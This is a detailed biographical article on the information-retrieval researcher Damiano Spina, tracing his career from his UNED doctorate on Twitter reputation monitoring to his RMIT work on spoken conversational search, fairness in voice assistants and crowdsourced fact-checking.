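# Damiano Spina: career from UNED in Madrid to RMIT University and ADM+S

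## Who is Damiano Spina, and what posts has he held?

Damiano Spina is a computer scientist at RMIT University in Melbourne. He works on information retrieval, the study of how systems such as search engines find and present the information a person needs. According to his RMIT University staff profile, *Damiano Spina*, he was a senior lecturer in the School of Computing Technologies as of 26 August 2026. He studies how people interact with search systems, including voice assistants. He also studies evaluation, or how to measure whether a search system works well and treats people and points of view fairly.

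He took his doctorate in Madrid, worked briefly as a data scientist in London, and has been at RMIT since about 2015.

### The field, through one question

Suppose someone types "Is it safe to reheat rice?" into a search engine. The engine has already built an index that records which pages contain each word. It uses the index to find pages about reheating and rice, then scores them and shows them in order of score. A rare word such as "reheat" usually counts for more than a common one such as "safe", and engines add other signals, such as how many sites link to a page. Information retrieval covers all of this, as well as what the person does with the list afterwards.

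A second engine will probably return a different list. Researchers usually compare the two lists using a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of tasks (the rice question might be one of fifty) and human judgements of which documents help with each task. If the judges marked seven of the first engine's top ten pages as relevant and four of the second engine's, the engines score 0.7 and 0.4 on a measure called precision at ten. Researchers average these scores over all the tasks, and they can reuse the same judgements to test other engines. Precision at ten ignores order within the top ten, so a list with its good pages at the bottom scores as well as a list with them at the top. Much of the research on evaluation consists of finding faults like this and designing measures without them.

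The same person might instead be at the stove with wet hands, asking a smart speaker. People can skim ten results on a screen in a few seconds, but hearing them read aloud would take minutes, and a listener cannot glance back at the third one. The system has to pick out very little to say, so its choice matters more. A listener who hears only a forum post claiming that reheated rice is always fine has no sign that other pages disagree. Spoken conversational search is the study of searching by talking with a system that answers only in speech. It matters most to people who cannot see a screen or who have difficulty reading, though anyone who is driving or cooking is in much the same position.

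In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot first runs a search and takes a few passages from the results, such as a food agency's advice to cool rice quickly and keep it in the fridge. A language model then uses those passages to write an answer to the question. The search may miss the agency's page, or the model may leave out the advice about cooling. Judging the documents catches only the first failure, so anyone who evaluates a RAG system has to judge the written answer too. Spina was also a member of a team from RMIT and its partner centre ADM+S that won two international RAG competitions in 2025.

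### The institutions

Spina took his doctorate at the Universidad Nacional de Educación a Distancia (UNED), Spain's public distance-learning university, which has its headquarters in Madrid. RMIT, short for Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology, is also a public university.

The Australian Research Council (ARC) is the federal agency that funds much of the university research in Australia outside medicine. Its competitive schemes include the Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), a fellowship for researchers in the early years after their doctorate, and a scheme that funds Centres of Excellence. The Australian Research Council (2024) describes the purpose of the centres scheme as large-scale collaboration, with universities pooling their resources. Under the ARC's *Funding Rules for schemes under the Linkage Program for the year 2017* (2015), the programme that includes the centres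 pays an "administering organisation", in practice a university, rather than individuals. RMIT was likewise the formal recipient of the grant for Spina's own fellowship.

One of these centres is the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which RMIT hosts. It studies the use of software to make or shape decisions about people, and its stated aim is "responsible, ethical, and inclusive automated decision-making". Computer scientists work there with researchers from the humanities and social sciences. *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society*, from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), reports nodes in eight Australian universities and funding until 2027, while ADM+S itself gives the funding period as 2020 to 2026. The end date matters for Spina's career because a post at a centre presumably lasts no longer than the centre.

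Spina is an associate investigator at ADM+S, a title he holds in addition to his university job. Associate investigators have a formal place in the centre, but its chief investigators carry the main responsibility for its work under the grant. According to ADM+S's *Associate Investigators*, people with this title both lead and contribute to the centre's research programs and focus areas. There are about forty of them, including a dozen at RMIT.

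### The career, with dates

| Dates | Post or degree | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2014 | Defended his doctorate | UNED, Madrid |
| 2014 to 2015 | Data scientist | Signal AI, London |
| Start date unpublished; probably 2015, and by June 2016 | Postdoctoral research fellow | RMIT University |
| 1 November 2020 to 31 October 2023 or 2024 (records differ) | DECRA fellow | RMIT University |
| Promotion date unpublished; by September 2025, probably before the DECRA ended | Senior lecturer (current in August 2026) | RMIT University |
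| Appointment date unpublished; between 2020 and November 2025 | Associate investigator (current in August 2026) | ADM+S, RMIT node |

Half of these entries lack a firm date because RMIT's profile of Spina gives years for his one job outside universities but not for his academic posts.

The gap around Spina's arrival at RMIT is the easiest to narrow. On 3 September 2014, the RMIT computer scientist Lawrence Cavedon advertised a two-year research fellowship in spoken conversational search in *Research Fellowship at RMIT University (Melb, Australia)* (Cavedon, 2014). The post was for someone with a doctorate or very close to one. The fellow would develop ways to present search results through speech alone, working with Cavedon and Mark Sanderson, another RMIT specialist in search. Applications closed on 12 September, thirteen days before Spina defended his thesis.

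There is no record of whether Spina got this job, but his next publications fit it closely. The entry *Damiano Spina* in an online index of computing papers lists a paper on how long a spoken summary of a search result should be, from the 2015 conference of SIGIR, the main international group for search research. His co-authors were Sanderson, Cavedon and Johanne Trippas, then a doctoral student at RMIT. In October of that year the same four published a paper on finding topics in transcribed speech, this time with Spina as first author, according to the page *Spina Valenti, Damiano* on Consorcio Madroño's research portal for universities in the Madrid region.

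Supervising research degrees is stronger evidence of employment than co-authorship, though not proof. RMIT University's *Damiano Spina* (July 2026) lists the research degrees he has supervised and dates the first, on "audio-only" search, to 22 June 2016. He most likely moved to Melbourne during 2015, since his London job ran into that year. An undated entry in Research Data Australia, a national catalogue of research data and grants, confirms his title of postdoctoral research fellow and places him in RMIT's group for information storage, analysis and retrieval.

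Two records give different end dates for Spina's DECRA. The Australian Research Council's *Fair and Transparent Information Access in Spoken Conversational Assistants* (2021), an entry in the government's grant register, gives an approval date of 4 December 2019 and a term from 1 November 2020 to 31 October 2023. RMIT also gives the term as "2020-2023". Research Data Australia's *Discovery Early Career Researcher Award* has the same start date but an end date one year later, 31 October 2024. The register entry dates from August 2021, so a later extension would explain the difference, though there is no mention of one in either record.

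Spina was a senior lecturer by 1 September 2025, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) introduced him under that title in a public post, ACM (2025). As late as July 2026, ADM+S's *Damiano Spina* still described him as "Senior Lecturer and DECRA Fellow", although the fellowship had ended at least twenty months earlier on either set of dates. If that description was accurate when written, as it presumably was, he was promoted before the end of October 2024. It is unclear whether he first held the lower rank of lecturer.

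The same outdated line also helps date his ADM+S role. If the whole description was written during the fellowship, he was already an associate investigator by October 2024. He cannot have been one before the centre existed, and its funding began in 2020. Dela Cruz (2022), in *2021 Annual Report Published*, called 2021 the centre's first full year of activity, spent partly on recruiting researchers and staff. An appointment in the early 2020s is therefore plausible, but RMIT's profile shows only that he held the post by November 2025.

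### His present posts

Spina's main job is as a senior lecturer, the third of five academic ranks in Australia, above lecturer and below associate professor. RMIT's profile of 26 August 2026 is the latest dated record of his title, and there is no sign of a change since.

Supervising research students is a large part of Spina's work. RMIT lists him as a supervisor of eleven research degrees, from a 2016 project on spoken search to a March 2025 project on social conformity and the spread of misinformation among Generations X and Z. Project titles have changed with the field. One project dated May 2021 was still called "Learning Numeracy from Text and Application to Clinical Domain" on his profile in late 2025, but by May 2026 its title referred to numerical information "in the Era of Large Language Models". He also has administrative roles as a "responsible practice facilitator" for his school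 and as its representative on the academic governance committee of RMIT's college of science and technology.

Spina is RMIT's research lead at the Australian Internet Observatory, which grew out of ADM+S and serves researchers who study digital platforms. Platforms are hard to study from outside because each user sees a different feed and different advertisements, and no single researcher can see them all. The observatory therefore works on shared tools, infrastructure and training. In 2025 Spina shared its news about platform transparency, TikTok research and the tracking of election advertisements, along with a survey of what researchers needed from the observatory.

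RMIT's Centre for Human-AI Information Environments (CHAI) is separate from ADM+S and belongs to the university alone. Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences, co-founded the centre and directs it. RMIT University's *Centre for Human-AI Information Environments (CHAI)* listed thirty experts in May 2026, including a speech pathologist who works on technology for people with disability, a scholar of children's television and a socio-legal researcher on image-based abuse.

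On 14 May 2026, RMIT University's profile *Damiano Spina* listed Spina as CHAI's co-lead for "evaluation and measurement capability", a role that closely matches his research. By 26 August he was an executive member, which suggests that he helps run the whole centre. RMIT does not say whether he still holds the earlier role.

Outside the university, he is a member of the International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of researchers that gathers and assesses scientific evidence on threats to the information people rely on, such as misinformation. Given sits on the panel's committee for science and methodology.

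In mid-2025 he began a three-year appointment as an ACM Distinguished Speaker, which should run until mid-2028. The title is an honour, and it also lets event organisers choose a speaker and lecture from a catalogue, with ACM paying for the speaker's travel. Events with ties to ACM get priority because the travel budget is fixed, according to ACM's *Request a Speaker*. Speakers can be appointed more than once. University of Memphis' *Dipankar Dasgupta Named ACM Distinguished Speaker* (2025) reports a second selection for one of its professors.

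Spina's post as an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, one of the leading journals in information retrieval, probably gives him his most direct influence on other people's research. Associate editors find expert reviewers for the submissions they handle, weigh conflicting reviews and recommend whether to publish. In November 2025, RMIT University's *Damiano Spina* also listed him on the editorial board of *Information Processing & Management*. That entry had been removed by May 2026, although he still reviews papers for the journal. He also serves on the programme committees of several conferences, including SIGIR, where members review submitted papers and help decide which to accept.

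## What did he study in Madrid?

At UNED, Spina worked on online reputation monitoring, which means tracking what people say online about a company, product or person. By 2009 he was publishing on the subject with Julio Gonzalo and Enrique Amigó, researchers in the university's language-processing group. They later supervised his doctoral thesis, *Entity-based filtering and topic detection for online reputation monitoring in Twitter* (2014).

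An analyst at a public relations firm whose client is Apple needs to find every tweet about the company. A Twitter search for "apple" returns tweets about phones mixed with tweets about fruit and New York. Searching for "apple iphone" would miss complaints that use only the company's name, so the analyst keeps the broad search and reads through the irrelevant tweets. Tweets at the time had at most 140 characters, so they often contained little besides the name to show what they were about.

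People tweet about Apple constantly, which is unusual for a company. Most companies draw orders of magnitude fewer tweets than Twitter's trending topics, and methods for spotting trends depend on large numbers of tweets. Carrillo-de-Albornoz, Gonzalo and Amigó observed in *RepLab* (2019) that a typical client gets too many tweets to read by hand but too few for simple statistics.

Spina studied two parts of the analyst's job, filtering and topic detection. Filtering means deciding whether a tweet is about the client. Topic detection means grouping the remaining tweets by subject, so that the analyst can treat forty tweets about a branch closure as one item.

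### Building the test collections

Many firms already sold monitoring software, but researchers had no standard way to compare it because they lacked common data and measures and did not agree on which tasks the software should do. Spina helped to address this through three evaluation campaigns, events where many research teams run their systems on the same tasks and data.

The earliest was WePS-3 in 2010. Each team received a company's name, its home page and several hundred tweets containing the name, and had to separate the tweets about the company from the rest. In *WePS-3 Evaluation Campaign*, which Spina co-wrote, Amigó, Artiles and colleagues (2010) explain that they planned to label tweets for about 500 names but ended with 100. Most companies did not appear on Twitter often enough, and others had unsuitable names. For example, "British Airways" is unambiguous, and although people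 also shorten it to "British", hardly any tweets containing that word are about the airline.

The organisers recruited 902 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each of the 43,730 tweets got labels from five of them. At least four of the five agreed on 58% of the tweets. The vote was three to two on another 14%, and the organisers used the majority's label. They had checked 100 of these close votes and found the majority right about 80% of the time, so perhaps 3% of the whole collection is wrongly labelled because of close votes alone.

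Five teams took part. The best system labelled 83% of tweets correctly, partly by using hand-picked keywords. The best fully automatic system reached 75%. Labelling every tweet as unrelated would have scored 57%.

RepLab, which ran yearly from 2012 to 2014, used professionals instead of crowdworkers. Analysts from the public relations consultancy Llorente & Cuenca labelled the tweets in 2012, and in 2013 its experts trained and supervised thirteen annotators. This cost far more than crowdsourcing, but the labels recorded what people in the trade count as a threat to a reputation. Spina did not co-write the campaign's first overview, Amigó, Corujo and colleagues' *Overview of RepLab 2012* (2012), though he lists the 2012 campaign in his thesis among those he worked on. His part in 2013 is clearer, since he co-wrote that year's overview and UNED's *RepLab* page lists him as one of two contacts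 for the data.

In 2012 the companies in the test data differed from those in the training data, so a system could not rely on memorising the words that go with one client. The 2013 campaign used the same 61 carmakers, banks, universities and musicians for training and testing, which is closer to how a firm works with long-standing clients. Each came with at least 700 tweets for training and 1,500 later ones for testing. Annotators marked whether a tweet was about the client, whether it helped or hurt the client's reputation, which topic it belonged to and how urgent that topic was. The work took 21 person-months and produced more than half a million labels.

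### Filtering

Labelling the WePS-3 tweets suggested that a single word is often enough to tell whether a tweet is about a company. A tweet that contains both "apple" and "ipod" is almost certainly about the company, and one with "apple" and "crumble" is almost certainly not. In *Discovering Filter Keywords for Company Name Disambiguation in Twitter*, Spina, Gonzalo and Amigó (2013) called such words filter keywords and tested how useful they are for this task.

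They first used the human labels to find the best possible keywords for each company. The best five covered 28% of a company's tweets on average, and the best ten covered 40%. Then an annotator who could not see the tweets chose about ten keywords per company from its website and search results. Those covered only 15% of the tweets and were right 86% of the time. For the Fox entertainment company, the annotator picked words such as "tv" and "episodes", while the best keywords included "weather" and "denouncing", which are closer to the language of breaking news.

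A program that accepts any company name has to find the keywords without labelled tweets for that company. Spina and colleagues trained theirs on one set of companies and tested it on another, describing each candidate word by 18 features. One of the most useful was specificity:

specificity = (tweets in the company's stream that contain the word) ÷ (tweets in the whole collection that contain it)

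In an invented example, "crumble" appears in 18 tweets from the search for "apple" and in 20 tweets overall, so its specificity is 0.9. "Today" appears in 30 and 3,000, so its specificity is 0.01. A word with high specificity is likely to be a keyword, but specificity doesn't show whether the word suggests that a tweet is about the company or about something else. The word's association with the company's Wikipedia page helps to show which, since "ipod" is strongly linked to the page and "crumble" hardly at all.

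The program's keywords sorted 58% of the tweets with 75% accuracy. Spina and colleagues then used those tweets to train an ordinary classifier to label the rest, which brought overall accuracy to 73%. The same classifier reached 85% when trained on human labels. Without human labels, the method scored slightly below the best automatic system from WePS-3. The more useful finding is probably that the vocabulary of Twitter differs from that of company websites.

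A firm already has labelled tweets for its long-standing clients, and for them Spina found a simpler method, a bag-of-words classifier, more cost-effective. This kind of classifier ignores word order and uses only which words a tweet contains and how often. In a common version, it learns a weight for each word, positive if the word tends to appear in tweets about the client and negative if it does not. It then adds up the weights of the words in a new tweet and classifies the tweet as related if the total is above zero. About 700 labelled tweets per company were enough for the classifier to work well.

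Seven hundred labels are still a lot of work for every new client. Active learning reduces the work by choosing which tweets the analyst should label next. Spina used a form called margin sampling, which picks the tweets closest to the classifier's dividing line, where it is least sure. Here is an invented example for a bicycle maker called Falcon:

| Tweet | Weights learned so far | Total |
|---|---|---|
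| "New Falcon gears feel great" | new +0.6, gears +1.5 | +2.1 |
| "A falcon is nesting on the town hall" | nesting −1.8 | −1.8 |
| "Saw a falcon on my ride" | saw −0.8, ride +0.9 | +0.1 |

The first two totals are far from zero, so labels for those tweets would change little. The system selects the third tweet for the analyst to label. The analyst labels it as being about a bird, and retraining lowers the weights for "saw" and "ride". The next tweet about seeing a bird from a bicycle will probably have a total below zero.

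Spina's main result was that margin sampling can cut the work of creating the initial training set by 90% after the analyst has inspected 10% of the test data. At the minimum sizes used in RepLab 2013, this would mean about 70 labels at the start instead of 700, followed by about 150 during monitoring. The total of 220 is about two-thirds fewer, and the later labels come from monitoring that the analyst has to do anyway. Margin sampling also worked better than picking tweets at random, which Spina noted is not the case in many other language-processing tasks.

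### Sorting tweets by topic

In *Learning Similarity Functions for Topic Detection in Online Reputation Monitoring*, Spina, Gonzalo and Amigó (2014) trained a system to judge whether two tweets are about the same topic, whatever that topic is. They did this because new crises bring new topics, and a classifier that has only learned to recognise tweets about branch closures, for example, would not help with a crisis about something else.

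The training examples are pairs of tweets that annotators had already sorted, with each pair marked as sharing a topic or not. The system describes each pair by features of its content, such as shared words, and by signals specific to Twitter. From these it learns a similarity function, which turns the features of any pair into a score. Suppose one bank customer writes "Queue out the door on the High Street" and another writes "Forty minutes to pay in a cheque!" The tweets have no words in common, but if they share a hashtag and were posted minutes apart, a learned function can still give them a high score.

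A clustering algorithm then uses the scores to group the tweets. The RepLab baseline used a standard one that starts with each tweet in its own group and keeps merging the most similar groups until none are similar enough.

Most teams had done poorly at the task. UNED's own team, which included Spina, got the best topic-detection score at RepLab in 2013, 0.33 out of 1. The score combines precision and recall. Suppose the system puts four tweets in a group, three of them about a branch closure, and leaves two more closure tweets elsewhere. For a closure tweet in the group, precision is 3/4, because three of the group's four tweets share its topic. Recall is 3/5, because the group holds three of the topic's five tweets.

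The learned similarity function substantially outperformed earlier systems and came close to the rate at which human annotators agreed. Annotators often disagree about where one topic ends and the next begins, so the system was still some way from perfect. Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues say most of the disagreement concerned "organizational" topics, the steady background talk about a company. Sudden events, which matter most to an analyst, were easier for the systems.

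Using signals from Twitter gave better results than using content alone. Linking words in tweets to Wikipedia entries also helped by a statistically significant margin. But Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues report that when the researchers built assistants for working analysts, this linking mattered far less in daily use than how quickly the system retrained after an analyst corrected it.

### Amsterdam, Twitter trends and London

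Those assistants came out of LiMoSINe, a European Union project that also supported RepLab. The University of Amsterdam was a partner, and Spina wrote several papers with Maarten de Rijke's search research group there. In one, *Identifying Entity Aspects in Microblog Posts*, Spina, Meij and colleagues (2012) looked for the products, competitors and key people mentioned in tweets about a company. A simple statistic that favours words common in one company's tweets and rare elsewhere did significantly better than methods designed to find the targets of opinions. Considering only nouns improved every method they tried. Another paper, *A Corpus for Entity Profiling in Microblog Posts* (Spina, Meij and colleagues, 2012), presented a collection of labelled tweets for this task.

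The active learning research was also collaborative. *Towards an active learning system for company name disambiguation in microblog streams* (Peetz, Spina and colleagues, 2013) describes a joint Amsterdam and UNED entry to RepLab. The fuller study, Spina, Peetz and de Rijke's *Active Learning for Entity Filtering in Microblog Streams* (2015), appeared after Spina had left Madrid. Maria-Hendrike Peetz developed the idea further in her Amsterdam thesis, *Time-Aware Online Reputation Analysis*, which uses bursts of activity to help choose which tweets to show the analyst.

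Spina also studied trending topics, which attract huge numbers of tweets, with Arkaitz Zubiaga, another social media researcher. In 2011, they and two colleagues proposed a typology of what sets off a trend, and a 2015 article dealt with classifying trends in real time. In between, they worked with Amigó and Gonzalo on summarising scheduled events from the tweets about them.

Spina's next job, at Signal AI in London, was close to the subject of his thesis, since the company monitors news and other media for businesses.

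### Ties that lasted

Spina has kept working with his supervisors since moving to Australia. UNED's *Publicacións nas que colabora con Damiano Spina* lists 25 joint publications up to 2024, eight of them from 2018 or later.

Some of these concern the measures themselves, and RepLab shows why they need attention. If 90% of the tweets in a client's stream are about the client, a system that labels every tweet "related" is 90% accurate but useless. RepLab's organisers therefore also used a stricter measure, part of which multiplies the share of related tweets that a system finds by the share of unrelated tweets that it finds. For the useless system, this is 1 × 0, or zero. In 2013, the most accurate filtering system scored 93%, against 87% for a baseline, but the best result on the stricter measure was only 0.49 out of 1.

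Amigó writes down formal properties that any sensible measure should have, then checks which measures have them. One such property might be that moving a useful page up the list should improve the score, which rules out precision at ten. In 2018 Amigó, Spina and Jorge Carrillo-de-Albornoz applied this approach to measures of diversity, which give a search engine a higher score for covering different sides of a question instead of repeating one. They also proposed a new measure, rank-biased utility. At SIGIR in 2022 Amigó, Spina and Stefano Mizzaro examined when an engine should cut its list short. Precision at ten cannot measure this, because three good results score 0.3 whether the engine stops there or adds seven bad ones.

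The other long-running project is EXIST, a series of evaluation campaigns on detecting sexism in social media. The online index of computing papers lists Spina as a co-author of the EXIST overviews every year from 2022 to 2025, alongside Gonzalo and other researchers in Spain. The campaigns expanded from tweets to memes in 2024 and TikTok videos in 2025.

Since 2023 the EXIST overviews have had "learning with disagreement" in their titles. WePS-3 reduced a three-to-two vote to a single label, "related" or "unrelated", and dropped the two minority votes from the data. EXIST keeps the disagreement, so if four of six annotators find a joke sexist, a system can learn from that split instead of treating the joke as simply sexist. This makes more sense for sexism than for company names, because people can reasonably disagree about a joke, while there is usually one correct answer about which Apple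 a tweet means.

RepLab and EXIST are both part of CLEF, a European conference centred on evaluation campaigns. The conference took place in Madrid in September 2025, and Spina co-edited the proceedings with Gonzalo, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and seven others.

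## What did he work on after moving to RMIT?

Spina's research at RMIT began with spoken conversational search. He joined Lawrence Cavedon and Mark Sanderson, who had been recruiting for the subject in 2014, and the three supervised Johanne Trippas's doctorate on it. She finished in 2019 and won a university prize for her thesis, according to RMIT University's *Johanne Trippas*. Trippas is the first author of most of the group's papers on spoken search.

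The Australian Research Council and a company called Real Thing Entertainment helped fund the research, according to *Results Presentation Methods for a Spoken Conversational Search System* (Trippas, Spina and colleagues, 2015). The council's share came from a scheme for projects that universities run with outside partners. The council's grant may also have paid for Spina's postdoctoral post, but there is no record of who paid his salary.

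### Reading search results aloud

In 2015, assistants such as Siri and Google Now could say what a country's capital was. If a question had no short factual answer, they showed a list of links on the screen.

Reading the list of results aloud doesn't work well, because a listener can't glance back at earlier results and has to remember them. Trippas and colleagues add that speech is linear and lacks the layout that helps a reader decide what to skip. A spoken menu is shorter than a list, but the listener still has to remember the options. The system can instead ask questions to narrow the results, though in a long conversation the listener has to keep track of the earlier answers.

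The group's first experiment, presented at SIGIR in 2015, tested how long the summary of each search result should be. Workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks, compared Google's summaries with shortened versions, both as text and as audio, and chose the ones they preferred. Some queries had one clear meaning, while others were broad and covered several subtopics.

The workers preferred the full summaries when reading. When listening, they had no clear preference overall, but they clearly preferred the short versions for queries with one meaning. For these queries, the first two results got the most attention, as earlier research had found for results on a screen. For broad queries, the first and last results got the most attention. An assistant that reads out several sides of a question may give an advantage to the side it reads last. The experiment measured what people liked,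 so it can't show which summaries would have helped them find an answer.

A second experiment dealt with podcasts. Spina led the fuller account of this work, *Extracting Audio Summaries to Support Effective Spoken Document Search* (2016), written with Trippas and colleagues. A search engine can find a passage in a podcast by searching an automatic transcript, but these transcripts contain speech recognition errors. The researchers took podcasts from the ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, and asked crowdworkers to judge from short summaries whether each podcast was relevant to a query.

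Summaries chosen using automatic transcripts worked as well as those chosen using human transcripts, provided that the researchers corrected the transcription errors before showing the summaries. This correction stood in for playing the original recording, where listeners hear what the speaker said even if the software transcribed it wrongly. The errors matter only if they make the system pick the wrong clip.

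### Watching people search by voice

No system at the time could reliably hold a long conversation about a search, so in June 2016 the group studied pairs of people. One person, the seeker, received a short story that gave them a question to answer. In one story, the seeker has been eating spiced biscuits and wonders where cinnamon comes from. The other person, the intermediary, sat at a computer with a search engine. The two could not see each other and could communicate only by talking.

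Thirteen pairs took part, after two other pairs had tried out the set-up. The 26 participants had an average age of 30, and most were students. Each pair did three searches, each at a different level of difficulty, and had up to ten minutes for each. The order of the tasks varied between pairs.

In *How Do People Interact in Conversational Speech-Only Search Tasks*, their first analysis of the recordings, Trippas, Spina and colleagues looked at how the intermediary responded to the seeker's opening request. In 23 of the 39 searches, the intermediary talked about the request before giving any results, by asking the seeker to repeat it, suggesting a more precise version or confirming it. In 15, the intermediary went straight to the list of results, and in the other one, the intermediary opened a document and presented that.

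Simple factual searches took less than four minutes on average, and harder ones took more than seven. Seekers decided they had heard enough in 11 of the 13 simple searches but in only half of the 26 harder ones, and the remaining searches ran out of time.

The opening requests averaged 15 words. Some seekers rambled about what they wanted to know, while others tried to fit everything into one instruction. One person looking for uses for old car tyres spelled out both "tyres" and "tires" and asked for results from the past 12 months only. Seekers who made requests like this typically had the whole list of results read to them.

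The full analysis came in Trippas, Spina and colleagues' *Towards a Model for Spoken Conversational Search* (2019), which appeared in a journal in 2020. The researchers labelled all 1,044 turns in the conversations according to what each speaker was doing. They ended up with 84 labels, nearly all of which fell into eight groups:

| What the turn is about | Group | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
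| The search | Information request | Both | Asking which Australian state drinks the most |
| The search | Results presentation | Intermediary | Reading out a page on the history of cinnamon |
| The search | Search assistance | Both | Remarking that some results look irrelevant |
| The search | Search progression | Seeker | Saying that this is probably enough |
| The conversation | Discourse management | Both | Repeating a word that the other person missed |
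| The conversation | Grounding | Seeker | Restating a finding in one's own words |
| The conversation | Navigation | Seeker | Asking to open a particular result |
| The conversation | Visibility of system status | Both | Asking "Any luck?" |

The lower half of the table is more original because earlier models of search had largely left such talk out. On a screen, a loading symbol shows that something is happening. In one conversation, the intermediary instead said the search would take a second, and the seeker soon asked "Any luck?"

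Restating a finding can also reveal a misunderstanding. One intermediary reported that Australians in their twenties had the highest risk of harm from alcohol, but was unsure what this meant for how much they drank. The seeker concluded that they "consume a lot", which doesn't necessarily follow. Trippas and colleagues suggest that a search system could use such remarks as feedback on what the seeker understood. Presumably it could then correct the mistake.

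A second researcher relabelled all the turns to test how clear the labels were. Agreement was 0.59 for individual labels and 0.71 for the groups, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The labels also covered 94% of 666 turns from a similar dataset collected at Microsoft. But both datasets recorded conversations between two people, so the results do not show how people would talk to a machine, which might take longer to understand them and be more likely to take them literally. Spina and Trippas made the transcripts available to other researchers in *Spoken Conversational Search Dataset*.

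### The DECRA

Most tasks in the 2016 study had answers that the seeker could look up. Spina's fellowship project, "Fair and Transparent Information Access in Spoken Conversational Assistants", was about questions on which people disagree. He studied how an assistant can answer them fully through speech alone without creating or reinforcing bias.

Spina planned laboratory studies in which people would ask a smart speaker about controversial topics, and he expected the studies to lead to new ways of presenting the answers. The project was meant especially to help people with impaired vision or low literacy, including when making decisions such as how to vote.

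The Australian Research Council awarded A$422,022. The council's August 2021 record lists A$464,224.20, which is 10% more, the rate of Australia's goods and services tax.

The fellowship's end date is recorded as October 2023 in one source and October 2024 in Research Data Australia. There is some support for the later date. ADM+S's *Sachin Cherumanal presenting at ACM ICMI'24* reports that the fellowship paid for a doctoral student, Sachin Pathiyan Cherumanal, to visit Delft University of Technology from September to December 2023. The visit ended after the earlier date, although Spina could have set the money aside in advance. It led to a paper on misinformation in podcasts with Ujwal Gadiraju, a researcher at Delft.

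Pathiyan Cherumanal's doctoral project, on fairness in assistants' answers, began in October 2020, just before the fellowship. In 2021, Pathiyan Cherumanal and Spina published a paper with Falk Scholer and Bruce Croft on measuring whether a ranked list of arguments treats both sides fairly. This was a step towards testing spoken answers, since researchers need to measure how unfair an answer is before they can study its effects.

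The test was still a proposal in 2024. In *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search*, Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues (2024) planned to recruit 400 people online in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each would hear four short answers to a question such as "Should zoos exist?" and rate their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after listening.

Each answer argues either for or against, so there are 16 possible sequences. The researchers chose four of them to separate the effect of order from the effect of how many answers each side gets. For example, two answers in favour followed by two against give the sides equal numbers, but the listener hears one side first. The researchers cite an experiment in which biased on-screen rankings shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20%. Order could work differently in speech, because listeners in the 2015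 study paid most attention to the first and last results for broad queries.

The plan controls for several other influences. ChatGPT would shorten each argument to fewer than 30 words, and the same synthetic voice would read them all. Participants would ask the question aloud in their own words, but their wording would not change the answers they heard. Afterwards, to test their memory, they would try to put written versions of the answers back in the right order.

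With four sequences and five topics, 400 participants would give each sequence 100 people, but only about 20 on any given topic. The study could therefore detect a general effect of order much more easily than an effect that appears only for the topic of zoos.

Eye trackers can show which results someone reads on a screen, but nothing comparable exists for listening. A companion paper, *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues, 2024), proposed using wearable sensors, which record signals from the body, alongside other instruments. This paper is also a proposal, though in 2025 Kaixin Ji, Spina and others published a dataset of sensor recordings of people looking for information.

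As of November 2025, the online index of computing papers listed no publication by Spina with results from the 400-person study. It was apparently still an open question whether the order of spoken answers changes people's opinions, which is close to the fellowship's central question.

### Can crowdworkers judge political statements?

Spina's other main subject at RMIT has been misinformation. Professional fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what politicians say, so several researchers have tested whether ordinary people, recruited and paid online, could help. Spina has studied this since 2018 with Stefano Mizzaro and Kevin Roitero at the University of Udine in Italy and Gianluca Demartini at the University of Queensland.

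In the main experiment of *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues asked crowdworkers in the United States to rate the truth of politicians' statements. The workers had to look for evidence with a search engine the researchers set up for the task. They also answered questions about their politics and took tests of reasoning. The researchers compared the workers' ratings with those of experts. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which devotes a chapter to the experiment, adds that the researchers wanted to know which sources the workers relied on.

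The researchers used three rating scales, with 3, 6 and 100 levels. A finer scale lets workers distinguish a slight exaggeration from a half-truth, but it also gives them more room to disagree. Agreement among the workers was low on all three scales.

The ratings became much more useful when the researchers merged neighbouring levels. Suppose four people rate a false statement 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a six-level scale, where 1 is completely false. Only two give the same rating, but all four put the statement in the lower half. After this merging, the workers' judgements agreed well with the experts' and accurately separated true statements from false ones.

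*The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) reports that a related study, also co-written by Spina, found that workers' political backgrounds strongly affected how well they did, and that workers preferred scales with fewer levels. The political effect is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use crowdworkers in large numbers, because adding more workers reduces the effect of random mistakes but does not help if most of them lean the same way.

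The group then had workers judge statements about COVID-19, and one study followed their judgements over time. They also asked workers to rate several aspects of a statement instead of giving a single score for truth. In 2024 David La Barbera, Spina and six others published "Crowdsourced Fact-checking: Does It Actually Work?"

The 2020 experiment suggests that crowdworkers can roughly sort true statements from false ones, but that individual workers are too inconsistent for finer grading. Roitero and colleagues wanted software, crowdworkers and professional fact-checkers to work together, with the level of agreement among the crowdworkers helping to show which statements need an expert's attention.

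### Research students

Several projects that RMIT University lists under Spina's supervision continue these two subjects. One from 2022 is about measuring cognitive bias with wearable devices, as in Ji's papers. Two from February 2024 deal with misinformation and news. One of these is about what makes people change their judgements when they receive political information that may be false, and the other is about using generative AI to get verified news to marginalised communities.

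Other students have worked on evaluation. A project dated 2019 was about "dynamic" search systems, which revise their results as the user reacts to them. It matches a series of papers that Ameer Albahem wrote with Spina, Scholer and Cavedon about which measures capture both how useful the results are and how much effort the user makes.

### Industry partners

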